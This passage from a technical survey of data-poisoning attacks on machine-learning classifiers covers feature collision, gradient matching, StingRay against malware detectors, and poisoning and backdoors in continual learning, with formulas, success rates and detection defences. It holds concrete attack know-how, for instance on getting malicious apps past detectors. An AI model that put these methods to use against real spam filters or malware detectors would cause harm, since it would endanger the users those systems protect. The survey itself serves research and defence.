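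Updating an existing classifier could make an attack easier or harder. Suppose the archive holds 120 honest examples of a group, but today's update contains only two of them. If only the update mattered, a handful of poison points might be enough. But the network has already learned from the other 118, and a small update may not override them. The subpopulation experiments don't show whether updating makes the attack easier or harder, because they train on all the honest and poisoned examples in one run.

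Zhao and Lao come closest to answering the question, since their networks had already learned the task from clean data. Their results suggest that the damage depends heavily on the learning rate and the size of the update. But they measured it after a single poisoned update, so they don't show whether an attacker could spread the poison thinly over many updates, or how quickly clean pictures of trucks would repair the network. When a network also has to learn new classes over time, the poison may reduce its accuracy on classes that it learned earlier or has yet to learn.

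## Instance-level attacks on neural networks

The simplest way to make a network misclassify one input is to submit that input with the wrong label. Large networks can memorise individual training examples, so a single poison point may be enough. This fails if the attacker doesn't control the labels, for example when antivirus engines check submitted files or a moderator reviews reported pictures. Researchers have therefore concentrated on clean-label attacks.

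### Feature collision

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) start with the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email, much like the focused attack on SpamBayes, but their experiments used photographs.

An image network first turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. Its last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. Two pictures that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. An attacker who wants the network to classify a particular photograph of a fish as a dog can use this as follows:

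1. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph of a dog, called the base image.
2. The attacker changes its pixels slightly to bring its features closer to those of the fish.
3. The attacker moves the pixels part of the way back towards the original, so that the picture still looks like the same dog.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 until the features nearly match, the attacker submits the picture. A human checker correctly labels it "dog".
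5. The operator retrains. To classify the poison point as a dog, the last layer shifts its boundary. The fish has almost the same features, so it ends up on the dog side as well.

With f(x) for the features of a picture x, t for the target and b for the base image, the poison point is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when the features match the target's, and the second is small when the picture resembles the base image. The number β sets the balance between them.

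The attack works because the last layer is linear. Let w be the difference between the dog weights and the fish weights, and let f(x) be the last layer's input for an image x. The dog-minus-fish scores of the poison point p and the target t differ by w · (f(p) − f(t)), which is at most ‖w‖ ‖f(p) − f(t)‖. If retraining raises the poison point's score above that limit, the network also classifies the target as a dog.

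Shafahi and colleagues tested an instance-level attack on InceptionV3, a large published network, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 attacks, each with a different target and a single poison point, and all of them succeeded. The retrained network misclassified each target, typically with more than 99% confidence. Its accuracy on other pictures, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.4.

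The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the network's weights. An attacker could plausibly know them when an operator builds on a published network, but is less likely to know those of a private spam filter. The training set was also small, with 1,801 pictures for 2,048 adjustable weights, so the last layer could fit every example, including the poison point. Shafahi and colleagues note that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible. With millions of honest submissions, the last layer might leave a single poisoned dog picture on the wrong side of the boundary.

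### Why retraining every layer needs more poison

When the operator retrains the whole network, the features can also change. Shafahi and colleagues continued training a small network already trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, as an operator updating an existing model would. They added one picture of a frog whose features matched those of an airplane. Training adjusted the early layers until the poison frog had frog features again, and the network still classified the airplane as an airplane. The boundary in the last layer barely moved, whereas in the dog and fish test it had rotated by 23 degrees on average.

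The attacker therefore has to make the poison points hard to separate from the target. Shafahi and colleagues did this by blending a faint copy of the target into each base image before matching the features:

b ← γt + (1 − γ)b

With γ = 0.3, the target contributes 30% of each pixel's value. The attack also uses many poison points made from different base images, because the network can't easily find a feature that separates all of them from the target. As the network learns to place the poison points in their labelled class, it moves the target toward that class too.

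Fifty poison images, about 0.1% of the training set, made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. The attack made it classify an airplane as a frog in 53% of attempts with randomly chosen airplanes, and in 70% with the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The attack needed matched features, varied base images and a faint copy of the target in each poison image.

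It is debatable whether such pictures are still clean-label. CIFAR-10 images are so small that a faint airplane behind a frog is often hard to see, but a reviewer who saw all 50 pictures side by side might notice the repeated shape.

### Gradient matching

*MetaPoison* (2020) describes the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from random weights. The attacker simulates several training steps to find out how each change to a poison point would affect the target. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Witches' Brew* that poisoning ImageNet this way would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own method, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

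If the attacker could submit the target with the wrong label, each training step on it would move the weights along a particular gradient, g_target. The attacker can't submit it, but can alter correctly labelled pictures of the desired class until their combined gradient, g_poison, points in nearly the same direction. The attacker minimises

1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression is zero when the gradients point in the same direction. Training on the altered dogs then has about the same effect as training on the fish labelled "dog". Accumulative poisoning relies on the same relation between gradients.

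The attacker needs one trained network of the same type and holds its weights fixed while computing both gradients. The attacker then adjusts the poison points in 250 small steps, keeping every pixel within a set distance of its original value. Geiping and colleagues repeated this from eight random starting points and kept the best result.

Many operators randomly shift, crop and flip images during training, which can disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker ignored it. The success rate was 91% when the attacker applied the same random changes while crafting the poison points.

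A network's weights change throughout training, but the attacker has matched the gradients for only one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues prove that the loss on the target with the wrong label falls at every step if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. They also found that the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but became negative after the early phase of training on clean data.

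The strongest results in 2020 were:

| Data and system | Share of training images altered | Largest pixel change, out of 255 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | 1% | 16 | 90% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer network | 0.05% | 8 | 80% |
| ImageNet, Google's Cloud AutoML service | 0.1% | 32 | 1 run in 5 |

In the same CIFAR-10 test, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 1.25% for feature collision without the faint copy of the target.

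The AutoML test is the closest to a real attack, because Google's service trained a network whose design the attacker didn't know. The wrong label was among the network's top five predictions in all five runs but ranked first in only one. All five runs used the same target, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would work on others.

Even 0.05% of ImageNet is more than 500 pictures. An attacker could post that many from a few accounts, but the operator would have to accept nearly all of them into training to match the experiment.

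### Attackers with limited knowledge

Feature collision and gradient matching depend on a network the attacker can inspect or imitate. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the attacker knows less. "FAIL" stands for the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the training instances the attacker has, and leverage, meaning the features the attacker can change.

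The StingRay attack also works on classifiers that are not neural networks. The attacker collects examples that resemble the target but already have the label the attacker wants the target to receive, and copies some of the target's features into them. The attacker trains a substitute model on these examples, drops any that noticeably worsen it, and adds more until the substitute misclassifies the target. If the substitute's overall performance falls too far, the attacker gives up.

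For example, a malware author trying to get a malicious Android app past a detector can take harmless apps and add a few of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it requests. The detector then learns that these features occur in harmless software. Suciu and colleagues simulated 1,717 such attacks on a copy of Drebin, a linear malware detector. They trained it on part of a collection of more than 120,000 apps and tested it on the rest. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded half the time and used 77 poison points on average, about 0.1% of the training set. The attack had a negligible effect on the detector's overall performance.

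The researchers also built working poison apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, the service that attackers used to deliver doctored files to antivirus companies, to check whether the apps would get the label the attack required. Of the apps made from software that VirusTotal still considered harmless, 89% were labeled harmless. An attacker doesn't need to control the labels in this case, and could test each app on VirusTotal before using it.

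Limited knowledge reduced the success rate, and the attacker often couldn't tell from the substitute model:

| Attacker's limitation | Success on the attacker's substitute | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Has a tenth of the training examples | 69% | 27% |
| Uses a different learning algorithm | 42% | 33% |
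| Can change only features from the app's manifest file | 32% | 32% |

Keeping some features secret therefore protected this detector much more than keeping the algorithm secret. Limiting what users can influence also helped. In a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, the attacker could change only the features that came from Twitter, and StingRay succeeded 6% of the time.

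Secrecy protected a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 much less. StingRay succeeded in 70% of attacks with full knowledge and in 62% to 78% under the various limitations. It needed only 16 poison points on average, but Suciu and colleagues put them in batches of 32 images, making up between an eighth and all of each batch. Few attackers could reach that proportion on a busy service. The attack was also less precise than the others. It lowered the network's overall performance by about 3% of its original level, mostly through errors on images similar to the target.

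### Testing the attacks on equal terms

These success rates come from different networks, data sets and limits on pixel changes. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared several attacks under the same conditions, including the convex polytope attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), which is designed to work on networks the attacker has never seen. The attacker surrounds the target with several poison points in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. If a linear last layer puts all the poison points on one side of its boundary, the target must be on that side too. Bullseye polytope is a later version of the same idea.

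The first column of results below comes from recreating each attack's original test. The other columns come from the common benchmark on CIFAR-10, where the attacker controlled 1% of the training images and could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer retrained, known network | Last layer retrained, unknown network | Whole network trained from random weights |
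|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

Ordinary training choices account for some of the drop. When the researchers changed only the training method, using a more common optimiser and random crops and flips, the success rate fell to 51% for feature collision and 19% for the convex polytope attack. The limit on pixel changes also mattered. Under the original settings, feature collision had made one picture of a cat so unrecognisable that a human checker would have been unlikely to label it "cat".

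Gradient matching did best against networks trained from random weights, but its 26% success rate is far below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported in *Witches' Brew*. They reported 30% on the benchmark that produced the 26% figure, and 41% when they crafted the poison points on six networks of three types. The benchmark's smaller pixel changes and unfamiliar networks probably explain most of the difference between 26% and 90%.

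Feature collision also depended on knowing the exact target. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target picture horizontally, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time. This dependence would defeat an attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a car, since the car never looks exactly the same twice. It matters less to a malware author, who can prepare the file in advance and send an identical copy later. Blocking somebody else's next email is harder, because the attacker can't know its exact contents in advance.

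Schwarzschild and colleagues found no consistent trend when they kept the poison at 1% and changed the size of the training set, so a result from 50,000 pictures can't be scaled to a service with 50 million by keeping the percentage the same. Experiments of this kind also usually replace clean training images with altered versions. Ordinary users can only add poison points and leave all the honest examples in place, which is harder.

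### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images, trying to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They repeated each of the 900 attacks on eight networks. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked on all eight networks and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

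They then looked for ways to predict the difficulty without running an attack. Their main measure is called ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA. The researcher trains a network on clean data M times for N epochs, and records after each epoch whether it classifies the target correctly:

EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (M × N)

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 networks and 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. An EPA near 1 means that the networks classified the image correctly from early in training onward. Such images should be harder to poison, because a few poison points have to change a prediction that the honest data consistently support.

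Results for the images with the highest and lowest EPA fit this prediction. Gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplanes with the highest EPA and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. However, some low-EPA images are doubtful targets. One car had an EPA of 0.03, so clean networks almost always misclassified it, and they may sometimes have already given it the label the attacker wanted.

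Another test largely avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues compared very high-EPA airplanes with airplanes that had an average EPA of 0.92 and that the finished network classified correctly with at least 98% confidence. The attack made the network misclassify 47% of the first group and 90% of the second as birds. The finished network's confidence was slightly higher for the second group, so it didn't predict this difference.

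Altering more of the training images helped surprisingly little against hard targets. In a test with ten high-EPA and ten low-EPA images, altering 1% of the training images succeeded against the high-EPA targets 64% of the time, and altering 5% raised this to only 73%. Against the low-EPA targets, altering just 0.1% succeeded 70% of the time.

EPA says nothing about which wrong label is easiest to produce, so Xu and colleagues propose two measures that depend on the label. The poisoning distance is the length of the shortest single training step on the target, with the wrong label, that changes the prediction:

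δ = the smallest η > 0 for which a network with weights w − η∇loss(w; t, y_wrong) classifies t as y_wrong

A larger δ suggests a harder attack. The other measure, τ, is a lower limit on the share of poison needed to reach the weights that this step produces. When the easiest and hardest wrong labels were compared for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, δ and τ each correctly indicated the easier one in eight classes. The average values of τ were between 0.04% and 0.34%, but these are minimums, and an attacker may need much more poison.

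The predictors are much weaker for ordinary targets than for extreme ones. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was −0.14 for gradient matching and −0.51 for Bullseye polytope, so EPA accounted for about 2% and 26% of the variation. EPA failed as a predictor on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test there, the attack succeeded against 66% of the high-EPA targets and 25% of the low-EPA ones, although low-EPA targets were expected to be easier to attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few pictures of each class to learn them well.

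The variation between targets helps attackers more when they can choose their target. A malware author with many versions of a program can pick one that is easy to poison, but a contractor who wants to block a particular rival's bid has to target that rival's email, even if it is hard to poison.

### Attacks on a model that keeps learning

Most of these experiments train a network once on a fixed dataset. In *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*, Burkard and Lagesse (2017) studied an instance-level attack on a model that learns from a stream. The model was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest gap it can find. They examined how the attack affects the usual performance measures, then proposed a new measure for detecting an attack in progress and compared it with the existing ones.

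The usual measures are poor at detecting instance-level attacks. If an attack makes one correct prediction wrong in a test set of 10,000, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. The operator also doesn't know which input to watch. A useful measure would have to detect the changes the poison points make to the model, or the errors they cause on inputs near the target.

An attacker needs the error to last only until the target arrives. How long it lasts depends on how the model is incrementally trained. If the operator retrains from random weights on all the data collected so far, each new version can learn the error again. The networks that Geiping and colleagues attacked all started from random weights, so this attack doesn't rely on any earlier version of the model.

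As an archive grows, the share of poison in it shrinks, which may weaken the attack. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, reducing the share from 1% to 0.1% lowered the success rate from 96% to 26% against high-EPA dogs and from 99% to 66% against low-EPA dogs. The error might therefore disappear sooner for high-EPA targets. But the researchers reduced the number of poison points instead of adding honest ones, so a growing archive could behave differently.

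If the operator uses a sliding window or updates after each example, later training may involve only clean data. The alignment measurements in *Witches' Brew* suggest that this would push the target back towards its correct class, since the gradients of clean batches mostly pointed against the attacker's goal. But the measurements come from an unpoisoned network, so they don't show how fast a poisoned one would recover. Suciu and colleagues measured success immediately after the poisoned batches, and Shafahi and colleagues measured it after training that still included the poison points, so neither result shows how later training on clean data would affect the attack.

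The number of correctly labeled messages needed to undo an attack might depend on how closely they resemble the target. In the toy spam filter, six poison points raised the score of a five-word message from −2 to 0.14, just enough to block it. Four ordinary ham messages would bring the target's score back below zero if each shared two of its words and also scored −2 before the attack. If the target itself arrives and the recipient clicks "not spam", that one correction is enough.

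If no honest mail contains the five words, the error stays. Regularisation doesn't remove it, because it shrinks all five weights by the same proportion and leaves the score positive. A target with unusual content may therefore stay misclassified for a long time. Corrections also depend on somebody noticing the mistake. A recipient may find a missing email in the spam folder, but a malicious file that gets past a detector may go unreported for months.

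An attacker can make the error more durable by submitting more poison points, but these also affect other messages more, which makes the attack easier to notice.

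## Networks that learn new classes in stages

A moderation system may need a category for a kind of scam that didn't exist when it was built. The operator could retrain the network on the whole archive, but that takes time and money, and some of the old data may be gone. The alternative is continual learning, in which the network trains on new data in stages, with little or no access to data from earlier stages.

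Networks that learn new classes in stages tend to forget what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of malicious network traffic trained in four stages. When each stage used only the newest data, the detector's final accuracy was about 0.5%.

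Stability is a network's ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity is its ability to learn new things. More of one usually means less of the other. An attacker can try to reduce either one, by making the network forget old classes or by stopping it from learning new ones.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three settings. In class-incremental learning, each stage brings new classes. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the inputs change. In task-incremental learning, each input comes with an identifier for its stage, which makes the problem easier.

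### How protections against forgetting preserve poison

One common protection against forgetting old classes is replay, in which the operator stores a small number of old examples, called the replay memory, and mixes them into the training data for each new stage. If a poison point gets into the memory, the network trains on it again at every later stage, even after the operator has deleted the rest of the batch it came from.

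Some systems train a second network to generate imitations of old examples instead of storing real ones. When Zhong and colleagues added a checkerboard trigger to some pictures of the digits 0 and 1, the generator later drew the checkerboard on 2s and 3s as well.

The other common protection is a penalty on changing important weights. At stage t, the operator chooses the weights w that minimise

average loss on the new data + ½ (w − w(t−1))ᵀ H(t) (w − w(t−1))

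Here w(t−1) is the list of weights after the previous stage, and the matrix H(t) sets how strongly the penalty resists each change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a widely used method, makes the penalty largest for the weights that mattered most in earlier stages. If the network learned something false from poisoned data in an earlier stage, the penalty also protects the weights that encode it. A related method, learning without forgetting (LwF), penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights.

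### Attacks on the stored examples

Ariffin and colleagues' detector reached 99.95% accuracy with replay. When they flipped the labels in the replay memory, accuracy fell to 0.53%, almost exactly what the detector achieved without replay, so the false labels seem to have cancelled the protection completely. The test's "1% budget" probably refers to the size of the memory, not the share of labels flipped, so the attacker may have needed to flip most of the stored labels. Changing stored labels also requires access that ordinary users don't have.

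The second attack planted a backdoor triggered by the timing of network packets. This trigger is practical because the sender can control the timing. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, while 95% to 100% of the malicious traffic with the trigger got past the detector.

Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, studied an attacker who knows much less. This attacker has none of the target's training or test data, sees only the labels the target network assigns, and can't query it interactively. The attacker trains a substitute network on other photographs and uses it to compute misleading changes to images, which then poison the stored examples.

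One study tested six continual-learning methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which the networks learned ten classes at a time. It combined four substitute networks with five ways of altering images. Five of the six methods typically misclassified about half of the altered images, and the sixth, WA, misclassified about a quarter. These rates measure how often the altered images fool the network, but not how much training on them damages it.

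A better measure of the damage is how much accuracy the network loses on classes it has already learned. With plain replay, the average loss was 5.5 to 15.2 percentage points, depending on the attack. With WA, accuracy on those classes rose in 19 of 20 tests. Networks also forget without an attack, so some of the loss under plain replay may be ordinary forgetting. Substitutes trained on the target's own data set were generally no more effective than those trained on other data, so keeping the training data secret may not offer much protection.

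Damage can also appear late. *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* describes an attack on systems that replay generated imitations of old examples. The network performs well on the poisoned stage at first and forgets it only during the next one, when the operator no longer has the original data. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* that the classifier learns to rely on a pattern in the poisoned images that the generator fails to reproduce in the replayed ones.

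### One poisoned stage can damage the others

Pawlak and colleagues gave their attacker access to the data of only one stage. The attacker can't see the network and doesn't optimise the poison points. In the main tests, the attacker blurred photographs but left their labels correct, and in that sense the attack is clean-label.

The attacker blurs the images in either all of the stage's classes or half of them. Blurring half the classes gives the network a shortcut, because it can tell the blurred classes from the sharp ones without learning what the objects look like.

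The table shows results for CIFAR-10, which the networks learned in five stages of two classes each. The attacker poisoned the third stage. The figures are percentage-point changes in final accuracy compared with the same training without poison.

| Training method | Classes blurred | Earlier classes | Poisoned classes | Later classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data at once | Both | +0.7 | −93.5 | +0.7 | −18.2 |
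| All data at once | One | +0.4 | −47.4 | +0.3 | −9.3 |
| In stages, with LwF | Both | −3.2 | −10.3 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| In stages, with LwF | One | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| In stages, with replay | Both | +0.8 | −74.8 | +0.5 | −14.5 |

When the network trained on everything at once, the poison ruined accuracy on the blurred classes but did not affect the others. The network had probably learned to identify those classes by their blur, so it assigned sharp pictures of them to other classes. With Learning without Forgetting (LwF), blurring one class did less harm to the poisoned stage but also harmed classes that the attacker had never seen.

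Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning. The damage does spread further there, but the total loss of accuracy is not always larger. Blurring both classes lowered the LwF network's overall accuracy by only 2.7 points, compared with 18.2 for the network that trained on everything at once. Before the attack, the LwF network's accuracy was 60.5% and the other network's was 93.1%, so learning in stages reduced accuracy more than any of these attacks did.

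In a test on CIFAR-100, making the LwF penalty ten times as strong reduced the damage to later classes from 12.6 to 7.4 points but increased the damage to earlier ones from 3.1 to 7.1. One likely reason for the increase is that a network with a weak penalty forgets the earlier classes anyway, which leaves less for the attack to damage.

Replay confined the damage to the poisoned classes, as the last row of the table shows. But the attacker had poisoned only one stage, so every stored example from earlier stages was clean. Pawlak and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that stored examples are always clean.

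The attacker also had to control almost all of the stage's data. On CIFAR-100, blurring 80% of the pictures in half of the stage's classes was much less effective than blurring all of them. An attacker might have that much control if the operator buys each new batch of data from a single supplier. On a service with many users, honest submissions would probably keep the attacker's share well below that level.

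### Blocking a class before it arrives

Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, tested whether an attacker can stop a network from learning a class the operator hasn't added yet. They ran more than 4,480 simulations, half of them without an attack for comparison. Each stage added one class, and each network used one of three continual-learning methods. iCaRL and ER-ACE rely on replay, while DER freezes its old feature layers and adds new ones.

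In the simplest attack, the attacker labels the examples of one class as a later class. For example, the network learns handwritten 2s labelled "9" before it has seen a real 9. When the real 9s arrive, they conflict with what the network has learned. In tests with iCaRL on handwritten digits, this lowered accuracy on the later class by as much as 62 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the largest drop was about 40 points, for DER.

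A user could rarely do this in practice, because a reporting form wouldn't offer a label for a category that doesn't exist yet. The opposite attack is more plausible, because users could carry it out through ordinary reports. The attacker submits pictures of the future class under an existing label, such as 9s labelled "2", as in Yang and Miller's attack with an unknown class.

This attack was less reliable. On handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy by up to 60 points, with the largest drop when the attacker replaced the first class with pictures of the last. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy on some later classes for the two replay methods but hardly at all for DER. It increased forgetting for all three methods by up to about 25 points.

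Kluss and Bunzel also tested four attacks that make small, calculated changes to images. These attacks require access to the network or a good copy of it. Two of them, which alter the images of the new class, reduced accuracy on that class to nearly zero in most cases. But the victim attacks on ordinary networks showed that an attacker who controls a class's training data can ruin accuracy on that class even if the network doesn't learn in stages.

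The other two attacks alter the images of an earlier class and leave the new class's data clean, so they better test whether an attacker can harm future learning without being obvious. Both were weak. One improved iCaRL's accuracy on the new class in five of eight cases, and the other usually lowered accuracy by at most 10 points. The strong evidence that poisoning can block a future class therefore comes from attacks that replace every label or every image in an earlier stage, which an operator could easily notice. Kluss and Bunzel left attacks on smaller parts of a stage to future work and didn't test any defences.

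### Backdoors that spread between stages

Zhong and colleagues tested backdoors in 11 continual-learning methods. Their attacker can change at most 5% of the data in a stage and knows nothing about the network or the other stages. The attacker adds a small checkerboard to the corner of some pictures and gives them all the same false label. The aim is to make the network misclassify any picture with the checkerboard, whichever stage the picture belongs to.

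The main tests used ten stages of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different order at each stage. Poisoning only the first stage was often enough to make the trigger work on all ten. With EWC, 60 poisoned pictures, equal to 0.1% of the first stage, reduced average accuracy on pictures with the trigger to 14.5%, about 80 points lower than without the attack.

Poisoning one stage affected later stages more than earlier ones. For one method with generated replay, poisoning the first stage reduced accuracy on triggered pictures from later stages to nearly zero, while poisoning the last stage reduced accuracy on those from earlier stages by only about 30 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network had already learned to recognise the earlier pictures by their genuine features, and that the protection against forgetting preserved this knowledge.

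An attacker can also spread the poison over several stages. Poisoning 1% of the data in each of three stages worked about as well as poisoning 5% of one stage. Repeated updates also give the attacker more chances. If each of ten independent attempts to get poison into a stage has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

These tests may exaggerate how long a backdoor lasts. The digits looked different at every stage, so the checkerboard was the only pattern that stayed the same. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor spread less, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the networks forgot it along with everything else.

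*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found existing backdoor attacks ineffective in continual learning because the weights change too much as the network learns new data. Better protection against forgetting may therefore make ordinary backdoors last longer. The paper also introduced two attacks that last. One places the backdoor in the parts of the network that change least. The other alters how the training program computes the loss, which somebody who only submits examples can't do.

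### When a penalty can contain the damage

Experiments can't show whether a better choice of penalty would have stopped an attack. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* addresses this question mathematically for methods that penalise weight changes, by analysing whether the model's error still shrinks to zero as the number of stages, T, grows. The answer depends on how many stages the attacker poisons, K, the budget for each attack, M, and whether the attacks push the model in a consistent direction. Here M limits the average squared size of the attacker's changes, not the number of poison points.

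| Stages poisoned | Budget per attack | Direction | Does the error shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all stages | Limited | Consistent | No guarantee |
| A fixed share of all stages | Grows at least as fast as T | Consistent or random | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Consistent or random | Yes, if the operator also detects and discards poisoned stages |
| A fixed share of all stages | Limited | Random, averaging zero | Yes |

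The proof for the first row uses a model that estimates a single number. At each stage the model receives one noisy measurement, and the penalty determines how far the estimate moves towards it:

new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × measurement

The value of c lies between 0 and 1, may differ from stage to stage, and is closer to 1 when the penalty is stronger. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every measurement. If e(t) is the expected error after stage t, then

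e(t) = c e(t−1) + (1 − c) Δ

Subtracting Δ from both sides gives e(t) − Δ = c (e(t−1) − Δ), so each stage multiplies the gap between the error and Δ by c. With c = 0.9, 99.5% of the gap is gone after 50 stages, and the estimate is wrong by almost exactly Δ. A penalty strong enough to keep the gap from ever closing would also keep the model from ever correcting its starting error, so no choice of penalty solves both problems.

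If the attacker instead adds random noise with a mean of zero, the model can average it out. Weighting all T measurements equally works best and leaves an error of about M/T in the squared estimate. As T grows, this error shrinks to zero if M is fixed, but not if M grows as fast as T.

A spammer who sends false "not spam" reports before every update pushes the filter in the same direction each time, as in the first row. A penalty on weight changes would slow this attack but might not stop it. The damage still has a limit, because the error in the example approaches Δ without exceeding it. The operator can reduce Δ by limiting how much of each update the spammer controls.

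The guarantees describe the long run, so they matter less against an instance-level attacker, who needs only one wrong answer.

### Detecting a poisoned stage

Checking accuracy on new data may not reveal these attacks. In continual learning, the operator often sets aside part of the new stage's data for testing, so if the attacker poisoned the whole stage, the test examples are poisoned too. In experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, accuracy on such examples looked reasonable while accuracy on clean pictures was much lower.

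They therefore tried to detect poison from the changes it makes inside the network, using what they call task vectors:

1. The operator saves a copy of the network before each stage.
2. After training, the operator runs the stage's data through the old and new versions and measures how far the average activations, the values that the layers compute, have moved.
3. The operator adds up these differences layer by layer. The total rises more steeply for poisoned stages, and the angle of the rise serves as the score.
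4. If the score is above a threshold, the operator restores the saved copy and skips the stage.

To set the threshold, the operator trains several times, with different random seeds, on an early stage they assume is clean, and uses the resulting scores. With the highest of these scores as the threshold, the method caught 80% of the attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred half of them. With the 90th percentile as the threshold, it caught 85% and 70%, respectively.

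At both settings, the method wrongly flagged about 2% of clean stages. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 45 clean stages and 20 poisoned stages per attack, in which case the 2% comes from a single false alarm. Even one false alarm in 45 would make an operator who updates daily discard about eight good updates a year. An attacker who poisons only part of a stage would also be harder to catch, since blurring only half the classes lowered the detection rate.

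The 2026 theory paper proposes a detector that compares successive updates. A large change in the weights may mean that the new data is poisoned or that it is correcting damage from earlier poison. The detector combines the two most recent updates to cancel the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score is unusually high, the operator discards both updates. For a linear model, the remaining error is then at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned stages and T is the total number of stages. If K doubles, T must quadruple to keep the same guarantee.

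In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100 stages, ten of them poisoned, the detector found every attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked network. But the attacker in that test added 10 to every feature of every training picture in the poisoned stages. Most users could not make such a crude change by submitting examples.

Replay did better than EWC in these tests when the attacker poisoned ten stages, because the clean stored examples counteracted the poisoning. Replay did considerably worse when the attacker could add carefully directed noise at every stage. For that case, the theory paper proposes a different defence, which adjusts the penalty to protect the features that the attacker can exploit most. This defence reduced the loss of accuracy.

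Zhong and colleagues looked for individual poison points instead of poisoned stages. Their method, activation clustering, splits the examples that the network assigns to each class into two groups by their activations. Pictures with a trigger tend to form their own group, because the network classifies them by the trigger. In one test, the suspicious group contained 3,021 pictures, including 2,896 of the 3,000 poisoned ones. The operator can then correct their labels and retrain.

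This test used a poison budget of 5%. The method relies on a group of roughly the right size, so the operator needs some idea of how much poison there is. Finding 60 poisoned pictures among 60,000 would probably be much harder.

### How far the tests resemble a spam filter

A spam filter always has the same two classes, but the content of both changes over time. Domain-incremental learning is therefore the closest of the three settings, though shuffling every pixel between stages changes the data far more than email changes in a week. The theory paper's experiments also keep the classes fixed, but they divide one data set at random, so the content doesn't drift at all.

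A spam filter also receives both ham and spam before every update. In most class-incremental tests, by contrast, each class appears in only one stage, which makes forgetting unusually severe. Ariffin and colleagues criticise earlier intrusion-detection research for showing the network harmless traffic only in the first stage, although a real detector sees it every day. They found that adding even a little harmless traffic to each stage reduced forgetting. Fresh ham may protect a spam filter in the same way, and it could also limit the spread of poison, much as clean stored examples did in work by Pawlak and colleagues.

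Most of the attacks in these experiments target whole classes or overall accuracy, and the backdoors need a trigger in the input. None of the experiments tests an attack that changes the prediction for a single, unaltered email or file, so they give little indication of how long an instance-level attack would last in a network that learns in stages.

The closest practical match is probably a malware detector that sorts files into families and adds new families as they appear. The author of a new family may at first be the only person with samples of it, and could supply nearly all the examples the detector uses to learn that class. Whoever uploaded the many variants of one ransomware file to VirusTotal may have come close to doing this.

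## Filtering submissions before training

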